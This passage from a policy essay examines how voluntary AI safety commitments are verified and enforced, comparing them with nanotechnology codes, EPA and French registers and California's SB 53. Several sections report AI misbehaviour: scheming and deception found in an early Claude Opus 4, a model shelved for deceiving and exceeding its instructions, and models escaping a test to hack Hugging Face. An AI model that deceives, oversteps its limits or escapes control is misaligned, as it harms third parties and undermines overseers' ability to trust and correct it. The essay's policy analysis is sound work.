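Private evaluators work on less secure terms. METR relies on donations and says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it unusually good access, showing it the model's reasoning and answering questions about how the model was trained. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot know whether the report would have been different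 without it. Some of the conclusions also relied on OpenAI's own answers, which METR could not fully check.

An evaluator can influence a release without being able to stop it. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic continued training, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. It also published Apollo's advice. Outside testing should work this way, but in this case it worked because Anthropic chose to act on the advice.

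The European Union's code of practice makes outside testing more of an obligation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the most capable models, though the companies still choose the evaluators. They can skip outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a suitable evaluator.

These tests also have technical limits. A few weeks of testing may miss abilities that users discover later, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. More importantly for verification, testing a model reveals little about the company. Testers may find that the model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company protects the model's weights properly or whether its managers overruled the safety staff.

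### Auditors and resident evaluators

To check those things, someone has to look inside the company. The closest existing practice is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, which Anthropic obtained in January 2025. The company pays a private auditor to examine how it manages AI risks. As with CENARIOS, the public can see the certificate but not the evidence behind it. The auditor can withhold the certificate but cannot stop the company from releasing a model.

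Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a stronger kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would have secure access to a developer's confidential information and check both its claims and its practices. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level is useful because "audited" could otherwise mean anything from an afternoon spent reading some documents to a year with full access.

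California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. Even under that bill, auditors would have had a reason to be lenient, since a developer that disliked a report could have hired a different auditor the next year.

Some people would go further and place evaluators inside AI companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can go wherever they need to. The plants pay fees to the commission and the commission pays the inspectors, so an operator cannot replace a strict inspector with a friendlier one. The commission can also order a reactor to shut down. Nobody currently has comparable access to a frontier AI company. It would be harder to arrange because the inspectors would need to understand a technology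 that changes much faster than a reactor, and they would see secrets worth a great deal to competitors.

| Check on AI companies | Who usually pays | Who grants access | What the public sees | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of published frameworks | Donors | Nobody needs to | All the findings | No |
| Tests by government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer | Selected findings | No |
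| Tests by METR | Donors | The developer | A report, sometimes with the developer's approval | No |
| Tests by contractors | The developer | The developer | Often a summary in the developer's own report | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | The developer | The developer | The certificate | No |

### Whether AI promises are better verified

Outsiders check the AI commitments more than they checked the nanotechnology codes. None of the eleven arrangements in Abbott and colleagues' review regularly sent a signatory's product to an independent tester, whereas several leading AI developers have let outsiders test important models before release. The AI safety frameworks are also specific enough for a reviewer to score, which a promise of "high standards" is not, and test results sometimes bear directly on a threshold in them.

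But this advantage is mostly confined to the product. AI is not obviously ahead in checking what happens inside companies. The NIOSH staff whose workplace visits Malloy found useful saw how people handled nanomaterials, although they were not checking promises. The central promise made at Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold. To verify it, an outsider would need to see the internal test results, the argument about what they meant and the final decision. They would also need to know about models that the company uses internally and has not released.

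The other difficulty is that a company can withdraw voluntary access or never grant it. At a British summit in November 2023, several developers supported government testing. The following April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the British institute anything close to access before release. Access improved later that year but remained unreliable. Time magazine reported in 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public. A company can also grant access too late for testers to do difficult work, and still truthfully say that outsiders tested the model.

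Nanomaterials were easier to check than AI models are. A toxicologist who distrusted a manufacturer could often order the material from a catalogue and test it without special access. Outside researchers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model. After release, they can pay to use it, but the developer may suspend their accounts if their tests break its terms of service, and many useful safety tests involve trying to make a model do forbidden things. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and other supporters signed a letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testers from such suspensions. Open-weight models are an exception, since a researcher who has downloaded one can keep testing it even if the developer objects.

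## What makes a voluntary promise costly to break

If an outsider catches a company breaking a voluntary promise, no official can fine the company for that alone, but it may still lose a lawsuit, a customer or some of its best engineers. Marchant calls this kind of pressure indirect enforcement. It works only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise.

### When a company keeps its word

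Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, q the probability that outsiders find out, and L what the company loses if they do. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

q × L > G

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has promised not to release a model until its safeguards pass a test, and the safeguards need another three months of work. While no rival sells a comparable model, most customers will wait, so each month of delay costs the developer $20 million. Once a rival has launched, customers start signing contracts with the rival, and each month costs $100 million. If the rival is on sale for h of the three months, the developer gains this much (in millions of dollars) by releasing its model now:

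G = 20 × (3 − h) + 100 × h = 60 + 80h

Suppose also that outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering the breach and that discovery would cost the developer $800 million. The expected loss is then $200 million.

| Rival's head start | Gain from breaking the promise | Expected loss | Does the developer keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 1 month | $140 million | $200 million | Yes |
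| 2 months | $220 million | $200 million | No |
| 3 months | $300 million | $200 million | No |

A two-month head start is enough to change the decision, although the model is just as dangerous. If outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the expected loss would be $400 million and the developer would keep its promise in every row of the table. Some managers may also keep a promise because they think they should, and they will keep it for longer than the table suggests. But a voluntary scheme also has to work for managers who don't feel that obligation, so a lot depends on the size of L.

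### Liability and the standard of care

Someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. A widely used code can help the court decide what a reasonable company would have done, even if the code is voluntary. Marchant (2014), in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, argued that this gave companies a reason to join voluntary programmes. A participant could point to its membership in court, while a company that had declined to join would look careless. He thought lawsuits over nanomaterials were highly likely. The lecture slides *Nanotechnology Governance* go further, describing codes as already creating a standard of care.

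That standard has had little chance to develop in court. In *AI Insurance*, Tournas and Bowman (2021) wrote that they knew of no public reports of significant claims over harm to human health from nanomaterials. Either the materials did little harm, or nobody could trace the harm to a manufacturer. In both cases, a company that ignored the codes paid no damages for it. Signing a code also has a legal disadvantage, because opposing lawyers can use the code to show where the company fell short.

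In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They later accused the company of loosening its own published rules on conversations about self-harm. This is close to what Marchant had in mind, because the parents used the company's voluntary rules as evidence against it.

Liability is a weaker deterrent for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can't pay more than it has, so beyond that point a worse disaster adds nothing to L. If a terrorist had used the model, a court would also have to decide how much the developer was to blame.

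### Insurance

Insurers can penalize careless companies before anyone is hurt, by charging them more or refusing to cover them. Large insurers took an early interest in nanotechnology, mainly because they feared another asbestos. Tournas and Bowman describe a 2002 report in which Munich Re warned of new kinds of claims for injury, property damage and financial loss. Swiss Re recommended precaution two years later. By 2007 Lloyd's of London was stressing that different nanomaterials carry different risks.

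Most insurers kept their existing policies and adjusted them where necessary. Lexington, an American insurer owned by AIG, did create a policy called NanoShield in 2010 for companies whose main business was making nanomaterials, but seems to have stopped offering it. Tournas and Bowman suggest there may have been too little need for it.

Marchant writes that some insurers made risk management programmes a condition of liability cover for nanotechnology. Tournas and Bowman mention no such condition, and Marchant called participation in the voluntary programmes disappointing, so the condition can't have persuaded many companies to join. Insurers that expect few claims have little reason to be strict about risk management.

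Tournas and Bowman propose that insurers act as "quasi-regulators" of AI. They note that none of the 634 programmes in the Arizona State University database involved insurance, and they expect insurers to refine their premiums as claims come in. This seems plausible for common harms such as data breaches. But nobody has a claims history for an engineered pandemic, so an insurer would have to guess both the risk and how much a given safeguard reduces it.

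Insurers may also avoid the risk altogether. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators to let them sell policies that exclude some AI liabilities. An insurer that excludes a risk no longer has a reason to ask how its clients manage it.

### Customers and public purchasing

Customers can refuse to buy from a company that ignores a code. The Swiss retailers applied similar pressure when they required safety data from their suppliers. *Nanotechnology Governance* reports that companies were beginning to include nanomaterials in environmental checks of their supply chains.

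In 2014, for *Changing me softly*, Arnaldi interviewed seven people in and around an Italian laboratory that tested nanomaterials and helped small companies use them safely. One researcher dismissed the European Commission's code of conduct as "just blah blah", and a certification company called it irrelevant to businesses. Companies came to the laboratory with practical problems, usually about improving a product or managing a risk. They valued checklists, measurable indicators and certificates they could show to clients. But the researchers thought that only a minority of companies were interested in managing nanomaterials responsibly, and that reluctant ones would act only if the rules were compulsory.

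There were only seven interviews, and five were with researchers at the laboratory or a sister facility, which had an interest in certification. Still, the interviews fit what happened to the nanotechnology codes, which were too vague to give customers anything specific to ask for.

For AI, Marchant proposed in 2019 that companies require their business partners to hold a certificate of compliance with a suitable code, and that research funders and journals impose similar conditions. Some certificates now exist, but customers mainly care about harm to themselves. A bank will avoid an AI system that deletes its records or leaks its data. It has much less reason to ask whether the same system would help a stranger make a pathogen, since the bank would be no worse off than anyone else.

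### Deceptive statements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Marchant suggested that it use this power against a company that publicly commits to a code and then fails to follow it. Companies could still choose whether to commit, but once they did, they could face FTC action for breaking the promise.

The FTC has enforced other voluntary promises. TRUSTe, which awarded a privacy label to websites, told the public that it rechecked every company with the label each year. In 2014 the FTC charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case. The FTC has also acted against companies that made exaggerated claims about AI products, including one that advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer. Both cases concerned what a company told customers about a service they used, whereas a safety framework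 mostly concerns risks to other people. When Marchant wrote, enforcing an AI code this way was still only a proposal.

The FTC would have had little basis for a case against companies that broke the nanotechnology codes, since it is hard to prove that a promise of "high standards" was false. Some promises in AI safety frameworks would be easier to test. For instance, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it does so on time. But Anthropic also describes its goals for improving its safeguards as "not hard commitments", so it would be difficult to argue that it had deceived anyone by missing one.

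### Staff and reputation

A company that breaks a promise may face public criticism and lose staff. Arnaldi cites research on such "soft sanctions", including a study that found factories complied better with labour standards when they were in countries with a free press and supplied wealthier, more socially aware consumers. Many nanomaterials companies were small and unknown to most consumers, so they had little public reputation to lose.

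The leading AI developers are famous, and they compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom joined a company because of its safety promises. Staff can also see things that outsiders can't, which raises q as well as L. Anthropic gives ordinary employees the unredacted versions of its risk reports, lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. OpenAI's framework allows employees to request a summary of test results, with some limits on sensitive information.

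A company can survive this pressure. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The two leaders of that research left in May 2024, and one complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Former staff told reporters that the team had never received its share of the computing power. OpenAI lost respected researchers and got some bad publicity, but its business kept growing. Employees who own shares in a company may also be reluctant to damage it.

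### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

A company has another way to avoid the cost of breaking a promise, which is to change the promise first. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains an exception for the situation in the lower rows of the table above. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it may lower them only if

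- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception soon after OpenAI published it. A reasonable argument for the exception is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before but are just as much of a burden. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from making the change quietly. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the first condition, and the third is a weak limit because the least careful developer determines how far the others may weaken their safeguards. If several companies had the same exception, each could remain slightly safer than the least careful developer while all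 of them became less safe.

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in August 2026. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. One of its unreleased models had recently gained access to outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

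These are substantial costs, and good evidence that the company took the danger seriously. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls. This may well have been consistent with the framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI was specifying them for a model it was already developing, while also preparing a new version of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and released GPT-6 Astra the same month.

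California's transparency law does not cover everything developers have promised. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and said that some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond those duties.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with necessary safety procedures. In the policy's change log, Anthropic had described the 2024 version as keeping "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

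Version 3.0 has no such unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic acknowledged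 that it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

In the policy itself, Anthropic gives most weight to competition. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

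Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. If it has a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when no rival has a head start, which is when waiting least harms its competitive position.

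Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the weakening of its policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic had presented its policy as an example for other companies, so they may weaken their own commitments too.

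Anthropic replies that the policy was always a "living document". When it wrote the first version in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots, but by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. A company that could never revise its rules would have to keep following some that had proved useless. It would probably also write vaguer rules in the first place, like those in most nanotechnology codes.

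The company has both loosened and strengthened its commitments. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not justify such protection. Anthropic (2026) describes an April 2026 revision that strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, though any company can do that without a policy.

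The reply is convincing for changes that follow from new knowledge about models or tests, but less so for the promise to pause. Anthropic could have foreseen that rivals might race ahead, which is when a promise to pause is most useful. If the promise always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic should have said so in the first version.

A company can keep its rules revisable and still make them harder to abandon under pressure. It could announce any weaker rule several months before the change takes effect, or apply that rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, which is a useful check. But the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first.

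### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

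OpenAI held back a more capable model that was nearly ready, even though the market was very competitive and no regulator had ordered it to. This is evidence that companies' safety standards sometimes affect their decisions.

OpenAI probably gave up less by this decision than it seems. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it had new products to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. Customers would have noticed these faults, whereas they might never notice that a model was unusually helpful to terrorists. OpenAI may therefore have had commercial as well as safety reasons for its decision.

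It is also unclear which promise OpenAI kept. Its 2025 framework sets no capability threshold for deception, and treats deception mainly as something that could undermine the safeguards on a model with other dangerous capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a requirement related to those safeguards, or an internal standard that OpenAI had never published. The public knows that the model fell short of a standard, but not what the standard required.

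Outsiders also can't learn much from a single case about how often a company applies its standard. Suppose two developers have each built ten models. One found that nine passed its safety tests, and shelved the tenth. The other found that five failed, released four of them anyway and shelved the worst. Outsiders would see nine releases and one cancellation from both. A single known case can also understate how often companies apply their standards. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's cancellation before the company confirmed it, and companies may have dropped other models without anyone hearing of it.

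Someone with access inside the company would have to count the cases in which a model failed a standard. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, though not of whether its decisions were right. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, partly in a secure environment on its premises. Assessors with this kind of access could ask for every failure, what the standard was at the time, and who decided what to do next. If they could publish even the totals, outsiders would know whether the GPT-6.1 Astra case was typical.

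## How voluntary rules become binding ones

Assessors who work inside an AI company by invitation can stay only as long as the company wants them. A law could give them a right to be there, and legislators might write a better law if a few companies had already tried the arrangement. Supporters of voluntary rules often hope the rules will lead to law in this way. To see how often that happens, we need to separate laws that voluntary rules helped shape from laws that merely came later.

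### What counts as a bridge

A voluntary scheme is a bridge to a binding rule if the rule uses information, wording, practices or institutions that the scheme produced. A regulator might use data from volunteers to decide which companies to exempt, or copy a definition from a code of conduct. A legislature might require every company to do what a few already do, or give legal powers to a body that began as a voluntary one.

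Being a bridge differs from Malloy's precursive function, which depends on what a scheme's designers expected. The Obama administration's privacy code was precursive but never became a bridge. The NIST cybersecurity framework became one when the White House required federal agencies to use it.

Resemblance between a voluntary code and a statute is weak evidence that the code influenced the statute, since the drafters of both may have copied the same older document or had the same obvious idea. The drafters' own account of what they used is much better evidence, and EPA left such an account for the Stewardship Program.

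### From the Stewardship Program to the 2017 reporting rule

From the start, EPA intended its voluntary programme to inform regulation. In 2005 its advisory committee wrote that a key outcome of the programme would be the information and experience needed to decide how to treat nanomaterials under TSCA. In January 2009, EPA named two possible next steps: a reporting rule to fill gaps in its knowledge of production, uses and exposures, and a testing rule to make up for the poor response to the In-Depth Program.

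EPA proposed the reporting rule on 6 April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017. It was the first federal environmental regulation with reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials, according to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). EPA later postponed the rule's effective date from May to August 2017.

EPA's 2015 proposal, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, shows the link to the voluntary programme most clearly. EPA reused the programme's reporting form, "slightly modified", and asked for the same information. It also gave the programme's failure as one reason for the rule, citing its own estimate that volunteers had reported only about 10% of the nanomaterials on the market.

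EPA also used the volunteers' data to design an exemption. Its usual reporting rules exempted small companies, defined as those with sales below $40 million that made no more than 100,000 pounds of a substance a year at any one site, and those with sales below $4 million however much they made. But EPA had by then reviewed more than 200 nanomaterials, some from the voluntary programme and some from notices of new chemicals, and at least 170 had production volumes below 22,000 pounds. The usual test would therefore have exempted many of the companies EPA most wanted to hear from. EPA dropped the weight limit and proposed to exempt only companies with sales below $4 million, a figure it raised to $11 million in the final rule.

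The Stewardship Program therefore linked voluntary rules to binding ones, but not everything that EPA carried over began with the program. EPA had modelled the voluntary form on its existing form for new chemicals, so some of the questions originally came from binding law.

The final rule, in the Federal Register (2017), covers manufacturers and processors of nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. They must report once on each distinct form of a material, giving what they know or can reasonably find out about its production, uses, exposures and health effects. Companies already making a material had a year to report, and companies planning a new form must normally report at least 135 days before production. EPA can penalise companies that fail to report, which it could not do under the voluntary programme.

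EPA also had to define its terms more exactly, because a company needs to know when it has broken the law. For example, when a manufacturer adjusts its process and produces slightly different particles, they count as a new form if the adjustment was meant to alter the material, and if both the average particle size and at least one other property relevant to safety change by more than seven standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much repeated measurements vary.) EPA gives the example of a powder with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5. The surface area would have to rise by more than 35 (7 × 5), to above 85, to meet that part of the test. A different shape or coating also makes a new form.

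Some companies objected that TSCA covers chemicals, not particle sizes, so EPA had no power to ask about different forms of one chemical. EPA replied that the statute let it require whatever reports it reasonably needed. This claim was narrower than the position that small size makes a chemical new, which EPA had declined to take in 2008.

Volunteers eventually received a small reward, which was not having to repeat anything they had already told EPA. More companies might have joined if EPA had promised in 2008 to count voluntary reports towards any later rule.

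But the rule made only the easier half of the programme compulsory. Companies still do not have to test anything, and EPA did not issue the testing rule it considered in 2009. A company that has never studied the toxicity of its product can therefore truthfully leave that part of the form blank. Companies can also still claim information as confidential, and EPA decided not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials based on the reports.

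### The French register

France made reporting compulsory without first running a voluntary scheme like the British or American ones. ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, traces the French register to the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national consultation on environmental policy that began in 2007. Parliament created the duty to report in July 2010, a decree set the details in February 2012, and the register opened on 1 January 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year must declare it annually.

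The register received far more submissions in its first year than the voluntary schemes had. About 670 French organisations submitted 2,776 declarations, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*, and foreign suppliers and their representatives brought the total to 3,409. The register's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), gives the later figures.

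| Scheme | Type | Who reported | What they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reporting scheme, 2006–2008 | Voluntary | Companies and universities | 13 submissions |
| Stewardship Program (Basic), 2008–2009 | Voluntary | 31 companies and associations | Reports on 132 nanomaterials |
| French register, 2013 | Compulsory | About 670 French organisations, plus foreign suppliers | 3,409 declarations |
| French register, 2015 | Compulsory | About 1,520 French organisations, plus foreign suppliers | 14,583 declarations |
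| French register, 2025 | Compulsory | 1,092 French organisations, plus foreign suppliers | 9,799 declarations |

The French total of 3,409 declarations is about 26 times the American programme's 132, but this does not show that compulsion produced 26 times as much information, because the same substance can be declared more than once. Each French declaration covers one substance handled by one organisation in one year. If a manufacturer sells a powder to a distributor, who sells it to another distributor, all three declare it, and they do so again the next year. Most declarants are distributors.

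Counting chemicals gives a fairer comparison. French declarations in 2013 covered 243 chemicals with distinct registry numbers, while the American volunteers had reported on 52 by September 2008, seven months into their programme. Compulsory reporting still shows a large advantage, with nearly five times as many chemicals in a much smaller economy, but the two schemes also covered different products and kinds of business.

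The French form also covers mainly a substance's identity, quantity and uses. The authorities can ask companies for data on toxicity and exposure, but by January 2026 they had never done so. In *Governance by Disclosure*, Snir (2013) similarly criticized disclosure rules in general, saying that governments were asking industry for too little information to assess the health risks and were making little of it public.

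Even the information France does require has often been poor. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* concluded after eight years of the register that missing and low-quality data made it hard to trace the materials or use the register for public health. Until 2022, companies could write "information unavailable" in some parts of the form. Since then, manufacturers and importers have had to fill in certain physical and chemical details. Despite the gaps, public bodies have still used the register to study industrial risks and workers' exposure, including exposure to titanium dioxide in construction.

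The French register's definition of a nanomaterial came largely from soft law, although no voluntary reporting scheme supplied the register's data or form. In October 2011 the European Commission published a non-binding recommended definition. It counted a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions, and allowed a lower share where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. The French decree, published four months later, used much the same wording, including the reasons for lowering the share, but it covers only deliberately made materials.

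### Cosmetics, REACH and Canada

The Commission's definition was later used in a much larger law, REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals. REACH requires companies to register the substances they make or import. The EU revised its annexes in 2018 to deal specifically with nanomaterials, and the new requirements have applied since 1 January 2020. ANSES explains that they refer to the 2011 definition. The recommendation shows how soft law can supply the wording of a binding rule, although it was not a scheme that companies could join.

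The EU adopted its cosmetics regulation in November 2009, before the 2011 recommendation, so the regulation could not have borrowed the recommendation's definition. It requires companies to notify the Commission before they sell most cosmetics containing nanomaterials, and to put the word "nano" beside those ingredients on the label. Swiss retailers had made a similar promise in 2008, to tell shoppers which products contained nanomaterials, but there is no sign that the EU took the idea from them. Listing a new kind of ingredient is an obvious enough idea that the two groups could have thought of it separately. Claire Auplat, whose survey Nanowerk summarised, describes both the cosmetics regulation and the French law as entirely new forms of regulation.

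Canada also made reporting mandatory from the beginning. Its officials were already preparing a mandatory survey when EPA wrote its 2009 report. They issued it in July 2015, requiring companies to provide information on any of 206 listed nanomaterials if they had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of that material during the previous year.

Britain's voluntary scheme did not lead to a compulsory British register. It had some influence abroad. EPA said it had learned from other countries' voluntary programmes that such schemes need confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. But EPA applied these lessons to another voluntary programme, so the British scheme contributed at most indirectly to the 2017 rule.

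### From the Seoul commitments to California's SB 53

The first binding rule to follow the frontier AI commitments did not last long. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. The White House commitments of that July had covered both safety testing and the protection of weights, and the administration presented the order as building on them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do this without Congress, which would have had to vote to repeal a statute.

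California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has proved more durable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that new provisions in SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

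This law built on company safety frameworks. In its opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made writing and publishing such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It then made the practice compulsory for the largest developers. One of the law's duties resembles a promise from the Seoul commitments.

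| | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced | Publish a framework that explains how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Who must comply | Companies that signed | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
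| If the company cannot keep a model below the threshold | Do not develop or deploy it | Do what the company's own framework says |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by the attorney general |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report them to a public authority | Report them to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

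A company can no longer avoid the duty by declining to sign, and it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. But the legislature did not copy the strongest part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model that remains too dangerous. The law requires companies to explain their own limits but does not set any for them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

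A company can also change its framework if it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, and the law did not prevent this. Companies may keep their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's document of May 2026 separates the two similarly. In principle, a company could then break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking its legally required framework, though SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

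A possible fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size, and it would hardly have affected the developer in the earlier hypothetical example, which stood to gain at least $60 million by breaking its promise. SB 53 probably has more influence by making breaches easier to discover, since it protects employees who report serious dangers and requires regular summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally.

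GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for future policy while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. EPA wanted much the same from the Stewardship Program. California has made this stage compulsory, so it should not have EPA's problem of companies choosing not to take part, but legislators will still have to decide what to do with the evidence.

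### The first tests of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop the model from acting against the intentions of its users or developers. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No penalty is publicly known. When a framework has legal force, unclear wording can lead to a legal dispute, which gives companies a reason to write more clearly or promise less.

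A more serious incident came in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. As Newsom signed it, the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had written the definition for a disaster, but the first well-known case was a break-in. Any early statute risks missing incidents in this way, which is an argument for reporting them voluntarily.

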